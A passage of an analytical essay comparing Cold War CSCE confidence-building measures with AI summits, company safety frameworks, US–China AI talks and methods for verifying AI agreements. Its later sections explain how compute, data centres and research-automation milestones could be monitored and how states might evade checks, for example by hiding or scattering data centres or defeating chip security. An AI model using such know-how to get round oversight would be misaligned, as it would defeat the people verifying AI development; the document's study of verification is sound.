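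Fisher cites an earlier, more sceptical paper by Macintosh when she lays out the possible answers: the measures may have shifted perceptions, helped along a shift that was already under way, or been largely irrelevant. She concludes that nobody has clearly established a causal link. Krepon (1998) is more confident, writing in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking* that confidence-building measures played "an essential role" in improving East–West relations. But he also counts the hotline between Washington and Moscow as such a measure, so his claim covers more than the CSCE.

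Some of the evidence for changed perceptions is weak. Rittberger and colleagues saw clear signs by 1988 that the Stockholm rules had influenced how Western leaders thought about military security, and they quoted approving remarks by Genscher, Reagan and Gorbachev. But politicians usually praise an agreement they have just signed, so these remarks show that the three leaders wanted the public to value the rules, not that they had become less suspicious.

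Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little sign that the measures made states confident of one another's good intentions. He gives three reasons. Governments bargained competitively over the terms, so the openness they agreed on was incomplete. Combining "confidence" with "security" led them to focus on what an opponent's army could do instead of what it meant to do. And they did not adapt the rules when new technology changed what states feared. To illustrate the first reason, he cites complaints in 1989 that Soviet units had used special names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to identify the regiments.

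His evidence counts against Macintosh but does not undermine the case that the rules hardened. States that trust each other have little need for inspections. Western governments demanded them in the early 1980s because they did not trust the Soviet Union, and the rules could grow stricter as long as both sides were willing to rely on checking instead of trust.

In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Marie-France Desjardins argues that supporters of confidence-building have oversold it and underrated the obstacles to meaningful agreements. In her view, it takes as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security and can fail just as easily. The long Madrid meeting supports her point about negotiation. She also criticises the habit of relabelling all sorts of co-operation as confidence-building, which could lead states to pursue the process at the expense of security.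 That objection applies better to the seminars and military contacts of the 1990s than to the inspections agreed in 1986.

Lachowski thinks it arguable whether confidence-building led directly to the CFE treaty, which followed Stockholm by four years. In theory, confidence-building prepares the way for "hard" arms control, meaning cuts in troops and weapons. He accepts that the measures may have been a catalyst, but he attributes the treaty to political change and peaceful revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. If he is right, a common cause explains both the measures and the treaty. The Soviet leader who accepted inspections in 1986 also accepted deep cuts in 1990, and he might have accepted the cuts even without the inspections.

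The CFE talks opened in March 1989, months before the revolutions that autumn, so the revolutions can explain the speed and terms of the treaty but not the decision to negotiate. Political change inside the Soviet Union can explain that decision, and it also began before the Stockholm agreement. Kosaka's claim that Stockholm opened the way is most persuasive for inspections, because the 1986 rules were a working precedent for treaties that needed similar ones. It is less persuasive for arms cuts, for which Stockholm offered no precedent. Lachowski himself wrote with Rotfeld in 2002 that the measures had "paved the way" for more substantial steps, and the two statements are compatible if the measures made hard arms control easier without causing it.

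### How much one case can settle

Several explanations will fit the table, because it has only seven rows and eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways. The rows are not independent, since the same states took part throughout and each text built on the last. Some scores could also reasonably change. If a leader counts as new only when he altered policy, 1983 becomes a "no" and the best match in the table disappears.

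The table omits other possible causes that hardly varied while the main rules were taking shape. Lachowski and Rotfeld list six background conditions for the dialogue, including the small number of main actors, the fear of nuclear war and a shared European culture. Fisher adds strong governments and civilian control of most armies. She judges that such factors may have been necessary but were not sufficient, and that political events triggered each new phase. Necessity is harder to support than the rest of her judgement, because Europe alone offers no evidence of what would have happened without a condition that was always present.

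Comparison with other regions helps a little, by showing that neither settled borders nor the European order of steps is necessary everywhere. In Europe, states settled their frontiers before they discussed military exercises, and aerial inspection was among the last measures they adopted. Fisher points out that India and Pakistan adopted modest measures without recognising each other's territorial claims, as did states in the Middle East, where aerial inspection was among the first measures.

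The military balance is a further complication. The thesis *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899–1987* concludes that military parity was necessary for Russian and Soviet leaders to sign agreements, and that they negotiated most seriously when they needed to move resources into the civilian economy. Bluth reports that Soviet commanders believed the conventional balance was shifting towards the West in the 1980s. That shift might have made an agreement more attractive in Moscow, but the same commanders were the strongest opponents of inspections. Gorbachev could have had economic, military and diplomatic reasons at once, and historians cannot determine how much each contributed.

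Rittberger and colleagues were similarly cautious only two years after Stockholm, finding that none of their explanations could fully account for the rules. The type of conflict and the policy changes inside the two superpowers explained most, while the balance of power between states mainly limited what was possible. They described their causal analysis as still in its infancy.

It is easier to rule claims out from a single case than to prove them. One exception is enough to show that a condition was not necessary, or not sufficient, for this set of rules, whatever else was happening at the time. For example, states agreed on the binding mandate without détente, so détente was not necessary for it.

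The positive explanation is less certain. The one that best fits the seven steps is that the rules hardened when governments had a meeting to attend and Moscow wanted something it could get by agreeing to them. Soviet leaders wanted recognised frontiers in 1975, a conference before the missiles arrived in 1983, and credibility in the West in 1986. At Belgrade the West refused what they asked for, and after 2014 Russia wanted things that no revision of the Vienna Document could provide. This explanation could become circular, because after any agreement one can say that both sides must have wanted it. To avoid that, one needs evidence from before the signing that shows what a government wanted. Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo in June 1986 are such evidence, but there is much less for 1983.

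## Do AI summits share the political conditions?

On that explanation, voluntary promises about AI could harden if governments kept meeting and each main rival wanted something it could get by agreeing. Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. None of the resulting declarations is legally binding, and most of the promises in them are vaguer than the Helsinki rule on manoeuvres.

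### Four summits, four sets of signatures

Britain called the first AI summit to discuss "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). They recognised that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work on the risks together (AI Safety Summit, 2023). But they did not define which models they were worried about or promise to tell one another about any of them. The Helsinki signatories had agreed to give one another at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops.

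The firmest part of the Bletchley agreement was the plan to meet again. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea would host a second summit within six months and France another about a year later. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament also lists two practical results. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

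| Summit | Main text signed by governments | Signatories | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | No | Yes | No |
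| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration, and a larger group of ministers went a little further. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the ministers aimed to develop proposals on severe risks in time for the summit in France. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign.

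The proposals did not appear in the Paris statement, which dealt mainly with access to AI, its effects on work and its energy use. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign. Britain declined for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

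All three governments signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and it committed governments that already had advanced models to very little. It had roughly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but they were no closer to agreeing on a common rule.

### The military summits

A separate series of meetings, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), deals with the use of AI by armed forces. Its record is easier to interpret because the subject stayed the same. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third meeting, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text.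 Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

So REAIM lost one rival power's support when the text became more specific and the other's at the next meeting. The CSCE's consensus rule prevented this by requiring both superpowers to agree to every measure.

### What became of the safety frameworks

The most concrete promise at any AI summit came from companies. Before Bletchley, British officials had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. On the first day in Seoul, 16 companies promised to do so under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's list of signatories includes Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

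Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the severe risks of its models and what it will do about them. It would also set thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. All 16 said they would publish before the summit in France, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This was hardening by the measures used for Helsinki, because in about six months a request from one government had become a public promise by named companies, with a deadline.

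The companies partly kept their promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the weeks before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories on 7 February 2025, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the total at 20. About a dozen of the 20 had published something by the Paris summit, which was the deadline, though xAI's framework was only a draft. Mistral AI, a French company, missed the deadline.

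Nobody at the Paris summit was assigned to read out that list. The summit had no session for reviewing the commitments, and its final statement did not mention which companies had kept them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* had reported that risk thresholds were to be decided in France. These would have replaced each company's own judgement with a common standard, but governments did not set them. In New Delhi, companies made new voluntary commitments on different subjects, such as sharing statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

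The promise did harden, but outside the summits. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Unlike the CSCE measures, these are legal duties. But California and the EU can impose them only on companies that do business there, and neither needed China's agreement to pass them. The summits may have helped by giving legislators something to copy, since a rule is easier to pass when the main companies have already agreed to do what it requires.

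Publication also leaves much to the company's discretion. In November 2026, the Labour MP Liam Byrne said while questioning the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a problem. Western governments faced much the same difficulty when the Soviet Union left the troop numbers out of a notice.

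### Membership, review and agenda

The CSCE had the same thirty-five members at Helsinki, Belgrade, Madrid and Stockholm, whereas the host of an AI summit chooses whom to invite. Even at Bletchley, China's place was uncertain. Its officials attended on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI, according to the South China Morning Post. The former prime minister Liz Truss had objected to inviting them, writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed".

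With an open guest list, no government can block a text for everyone else, but it is also easy to stay away. Malta gave way at Madrid because it would otherwise have stood alone, whereas the United States and Britain could refuse to sign in Paris with almost no consequences, and sign a different text a year later.

Governments at the AI summits also have no duty to review compliance, unlike the CSCE states at Belgrade. Bengio's report now appears regularly, but it covers what scientists know about AI's capabilities and risks, not what governments and companies have done about their promises.

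The agenda has also been unstable, as the summits' names suggest. Bletchley was a "safety" summit. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* summarised Seoul's themes as "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Paris was an "action" summit and New Delhi an "impact" summit. Each host chose the subjects it cared about, so the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul were not on the programme in Paris. At the CSCE, by contrast, military security stayed on the agenda even after the Belgrade meeting did nothing about it.

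Switzerland has said it will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It was one of the neutral states that helped write the Madrid mandate, but it will face the same problem as the earlier hosts, because its agenda will last only until another country hosts.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have done more with each other in 2026 than at the summits. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he and President Donald Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version of what they agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical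 except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese one refers to AI. The two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent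 says* (2026). This subject is close to what REAIM was set up to discuss, but neither country had endorsed REAIM's text nine months earlier.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found the same gap in the military understanding. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each side decides for itself when to use the channel, much as the Final Act let each state decide whether to give notice of smaller exercises.

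### Trade, chips and fear

The talks between the United States and China link AI to several other issues. Their officials discussed AI in September during wider consultations on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting also covered tariffs, farm goods and a trade truce that expires in January.

But the most obvious thing China might want in return for restraint on AI is advanced chips, and the United States has been tightening access to them. Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second tier, and that China was ordering few of them. He also said that American laboratories had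 to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and by that reasoning the United States cannot offer chips in exchange for restraint.

That leaves tariffs, which both governments care about but have no connection with AI. A bargain across subjects produced the Helsinki measures, but linking subjects also stalled the Belgrade meeting. Trump and Xi would make the final decisions on the tariff cuts and the truce at a fourth meeting, during the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. A quarrel there could end the AI dialogue too.

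The two governments seem to share some fear. Bessent described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", wording that could have appeared in the Final Act. Yet ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

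In the Cold War, advance notice could ease both alliances' fear of attack. With AI, governments have at least two fears, losing control of the technology and falling behind a rival. A rule that reduces the first fear can increase the second, because a government that slows down to be careful has to worry about whether its rival is slowing down too. It is hard to judge from Chinese leaders' agreement to talk how much they worry about losing control compared with falling behind, since either fear would give them reason to accept an alert channel.

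### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
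- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. The Manchester summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Russian state media report citing *The Economist*.

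The plan would supply some of what the AI summits lack. The G20 has a standing membership that includes the United States, China, India and the EU, and it meets every year. It also usually works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to accept any compact. The plan would not guarantee that AI stays at the top of the agenda, because Britain can put it there in 2027 but not in 2028.

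Burnham's list has an equivalent for verification, one of the Madrid mandate's four criteria, and he told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. The list does not specify how firmly governments would commit themselves or which developers or models the rules would cover. The Madrid mandate had settled both the wording and the area. Burnham fairly called his principles the start of a conversation, since they are closer to the French speech of 1978 than to the mandate of 1983.

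British officials present Britain as a go-between. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the phrase "honest broker". Burnham has also chosen his words carefully, telling the committee that he was using Trump's word, "guardrails", "because then we are all talking the same language". Britain can also offer the institute's expertise in testing models, and Burnham said he would open it to other countries.

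But Britain is an American ally and the home of Google DeepMind, so it resembles the British and West German diplomats of 1986 more than the neutrals of 1981. Those diplomats succeeded because Gorbachev had decided he wanted an agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the plan needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) relays a Politico story that mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The Enikos headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". If it becomes one, it could go ahead without the reluctant governments, but would then have the same weakness as REAIM.

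Burnham will also seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law in Britain, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This gives other governments a reason to believe he is serious about the compact, but it means that a failure in Manchester would delay British rules too. The safety frameworks became law in places that did not wait for the summits.

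### Eleven years against three

The table takes the time from the Helsinki Final Act to each later step and counts the same time from the Bletchley Declaration.

| CSCE step | Time after Helsinki | Same time after Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade meeting ends without new rules, March 1978 | 2 years 7 months | June 2026 |
| Madrid mandate, September 1983 | 8 years 1 month | December 2031 |
| Stockholm Document, September 1986 | 11 years 1 month | December 2034 |
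| First inspection, August 1987 | Just over 12 years | November 2035 |

On the CSCE's timeline, the AI summits are a few months past the equivalent of the Belgrade meeting, so it is unsurprising that their promises are still soft. Burnham is asking for something like a mandate after four years, half the time the CSCE took.

AI is changing faster than the military forces that the CSCE's measures covered. A Soviet tank division in 1986 was not very different from one in 1975, so governments lost little by taking eleven years to agree on a rule about them. The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies are now using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up development. It believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a comment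 from the British defence institute RUSI, cites Anthropic's chief executive as expecting systems better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks "almost certainly" by 2030. A Stockholm Document for AI in December 2034 would come more than four years after that.

However, governments spent little of the eleven years drafting. For much of that time they were not negotiating at all, or were waiting for a Soviet leader who wanted a result. In 2026 the United States and China went from an incident channel in September to "minimum guardrails" in November, which shows that two leaders can move quickly if they choose to, though so far they have done so on statements. At Helsinki and afterward, the slow part was getting armed forces to accept what the statements implied.

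### Early stage or drift

On a hopeful reading, the summits are at an early stage. Before Bletchley, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the summit and Britain's new institute would not deliver an international regulatory framework but could be important first steps. The institute has proved to be one, since it wrote the letter behind Burnham's plan. Similarly, the only useful result of the CSCE's Belgrade meeting was a date for the Madrid meeting.

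Others think the summits are drifting. RUSI's comment on the Paris summit found that the appetite for significant regulation had waned. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that rival regimes led by the G7 and by China could split the world's standards, and that new international bodies could turn out to be hollow. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) holds more bluntly that international AI governance has failed so far, and that the political economy of AI makes co-ordination "close to impossible" while the United States and China put national advantage first.

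Taken by themselves, the summits look more like drift. Each has produced a new text, but they have lacked the review of conduct and the continuing agenda that the CSCE had even at Belgrade. The hopeful reading fits better if the safety frameworks, the US–China dialogue and the G20 plan count as part of the same process, but then most of the progress is now happening outside the summits.

### Who borrows from Helsinki

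Several writers have applied confidence-building to AI, usually starting from the Cold War in general rather than the CSCE. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposed measures for military AI, including an agreement on incidents between autonomous weapons modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, reported on a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Participants recommended crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, and joint exercises to find the models' weaknesses. Journalists have preferred the hotline comparison, and a ChinaTechNews.com headline described the US–China channel as "nuclear-hotline-style".

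These proposals borrow the CSCE's measures but mostly leave out how those measures hardened. Two governments can set up a hotline in a few months because it obliges neither to reveal anything. The CSCE's experience is more relevant to what happens afterwards, when one side asks for a lower threshold or a visit.

The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock* offers the strongest case against expecting a repeat of Helsinki, although it is not about that comparison. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and to plan how to use the aftermath to start co-ordination. Rules, in this view, come in a rush after a disaster rather than from patient review meetings. The European record only partly supports this. More than a decade passed between the Cuban crisis and the Final Act, and neither the pressure on Poland nor Chernobyl explains why the Soviet Union accepted stricter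 rules. But delegates did have drafts on the table during both of those later crises, and the paper also recommends preparing before a crisis.

Shoker and colleagues raise a different difficulty: most developers of advanced models are not governments. The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act commanded the armies it covered. At the Seoul summit, ministers signed one text and companies signed another, and the two lists of signatories did not match. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, promised to publish a safety framework, but the Chinese government signed nothing there.

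## Could AI pledges be notified and inspected like troop exercises?

The Stockholm rules worked partly because governments chose something they could measure. A host could count 13,000 troops, and its neighbours could roughly check the figure by satellite. The number of troops also bore some relation to danger, because an invasion needs a large army in one place. A similar rule for AI would need a quantity that developers can count, that outsiders can see and that rises with the danger.

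### What would replace 13,000 troops?

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, starts at 10²⁶. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for Nvidia's H100. Ten thousand such chips would reach the European threshold in 29 days, and 30,000 would reach the Californian one in about 96.

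A developer can calculate its training compute from the model's design and the amount of data, but outsiders cannot easily do so because a data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Compute is also only loosely linked to danger, and Scher and Thiergart (2025) use it only as a proxy in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They write that governments might ideally approve each developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but that the field's understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped for this.

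Data-centre capacity, measured in chips or electrical power, is easier to see. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters and large training runs to the US government, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Satellites can usually spot a building that uses as much power as a town. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a government could put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread the chips over many small sites. Capacity also shows only what an owner could do with its chips, just as the Vienna Document's lists of army units showed only what an army could do.

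The most direct indicator of the danger would be a milestone in AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham was about this risk. But developers cannot yet measure such a milestone precisely.

| Measure | Can it be counted? | Can outsiders see it? | Does it track the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
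| Troops and tanks | Yes | Largely, by satellite | Fairly well |
| Training compute | Yes, by the developer | Only with access to chips or records | Loosely, and less each year |
| Data-centre capacity | Yes | Mostly | Weakly, because one site has many uses |
| Research-automation milestone | Only roughly | Only from inside the company | Most directly |

Among the three AI measures, the easiest to check is the least informative about danger.

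### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's safety framework already includes a research-automation threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but did not take part in its study of the company, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

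That study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose redactions Byrne raised with Burnham. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

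Military inspectors also struggled to tell how large an exercise was, but they rarely faced this much uncertainty. With the same proportional range, an exercise estimated at 13,000 troops could have involved between 8,450 and 19,500, and nobody could have said whether the host had to notify its neighbours, notify them and invite observers, or do neither.

A company close to the threshold can use this uncertainty. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that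 catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Russia and Belarus had similarly reported a troop figure just under a threshold for Zapad-2017, but foreign officers could have tried to count the soldiers.

The factor also depends on what one measures. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while overall progress doubles, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If they supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the labour. Since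 ideas also become harder to find, Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of about ten, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff informally report. The same company could therefore truthfully declare a factor of 2 for overall progress, 3 for algorithms or 10 for labour, and a common rule would have to specify which to report.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve. One reason in Anthropic's case is that its models are approaching the maximum score on its benchmarks, which leaves less room for a better model to score higher.

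### Google's report on itself

Google gave outsiders less usable information about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was not significantly accelerating the company's AI research from end to end, but was automating some components while humans remained involved.

On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

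Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work while progress continues at its old pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The situation might also have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu might have used the term loosely. Outsiders cannot tell, because they have only Google's word. The company's report includes sections on independent external testing in its assessments of weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation, but not in its assessment of AI research. Other governments were in much the same position in 1981, when they heard that the Soyuz-81 exercise did not exceed 25,000 troops.

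### What developers must already report

The EU's AI Act already makes some reporting compulsory. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and must report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty comes closest to a notice of research automation, because a company may use a model for research long before releasing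 it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Courts can enforce these duties, unlike the Stockholm rules. But the reports go to the developer's regulator, and neither law requires officials in Brussels or Sacramento to tell Beijing anything. For a Stockholm-style exchange, governments would have to agree to give their rivals part of what they receive.

### From hotlines to checking

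Early proposals for confidence-building in AI did not depend on a threshold. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested, besides their proposed agreement on incidents, that armed forces should be more open about how they test AI, keep autonomous weapons out of some areas and maintain human control over nuclear launches. In 2023 Shoker and colleagues reported on the workshop, which also recommended marking AI-generated content and sharing data for evaluating models.

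Governments and companies have since adopted several of these ideas in some form. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China now have their incident channel, and leading developers publish long descriptions of new models. None of these steps lets one government check another's claims.

Researchers have also studied how such checks might work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods of detecting unauthorised training or data centres. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and others depend on rules for advanced hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. Amodo's *AI Verification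 is needed for the US & China* argues for government funding of verification tools, which it says would let both countries pace automated AI development without "having to naively trust one another".

### Chips, data centres and declared work

Baker and colleagues start, like the Stockholm negotiators, from what each side declares. Owners of large amounts of computing power would declare their chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have four things to establish:

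1. The declared computation really produced the model or output.
2. The model, data and code comply with the agreed rule.
3. Known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

The first two resemble inspecting an announced exercise, and the last two resemble looking for an unannounced one. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so strong tests of declared models would achieve little if it could hide a data centre.

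Baker and colleagues group the most promising methods into six "layers", each of which might eventually cover all four checks on its own. Three use hardware: features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and separate sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. The table combines some of these layers and adds two narrower methods, chip counting and site inspections.

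| Method | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counting | Inspectors trace chips from factory to data centre, using records and identification numbers | Harder for chips already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | Satellite images and supplier records identify sites for inspectors to visit | Uses familiar techniques, but can miss hidden or scattered sites |
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and keep signed records of their work | Versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
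| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and repeated calculations | Sensors estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors repeat samples of it | Needs further research and many new devices |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or answer agreed questions | Possible now, but of uncertain reliability |
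| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence without the other side's help | In use now, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

Repeating calculations works like a financial audit. A developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data and code it used. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the computation on hardware they trust and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Sensors that measure electricity use, for example, would help show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the work the chips had done.

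The number of devices is a practical problem. Precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would make undeclared work easier to hide.

Checks that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Hiding a violation from so many people would be difficult, though a government could confine it to a small, closely watched group. Automation would make concealment easier by reducing the number of people who know what a laboratory is doing. Whistleblowing may therefore become less reliable just as developers reach the milestones that most need checking. Baker and colleagues reply that people would probably still run the organisations, maintain the data centres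 and oversee the models.

### Inspecting without seeing the secrets

Trade secrets are a serious obstacle to inspection, because an inspector who understands a new training method can take the knowledge home. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of having a report. He wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version, but a foreign inspector would have no subpoena power.

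Cryptography may make some checks possible without exposing secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes one arrangement:

1. When the developer runs a computation, its hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment", a code that identifies the data without revealing them.
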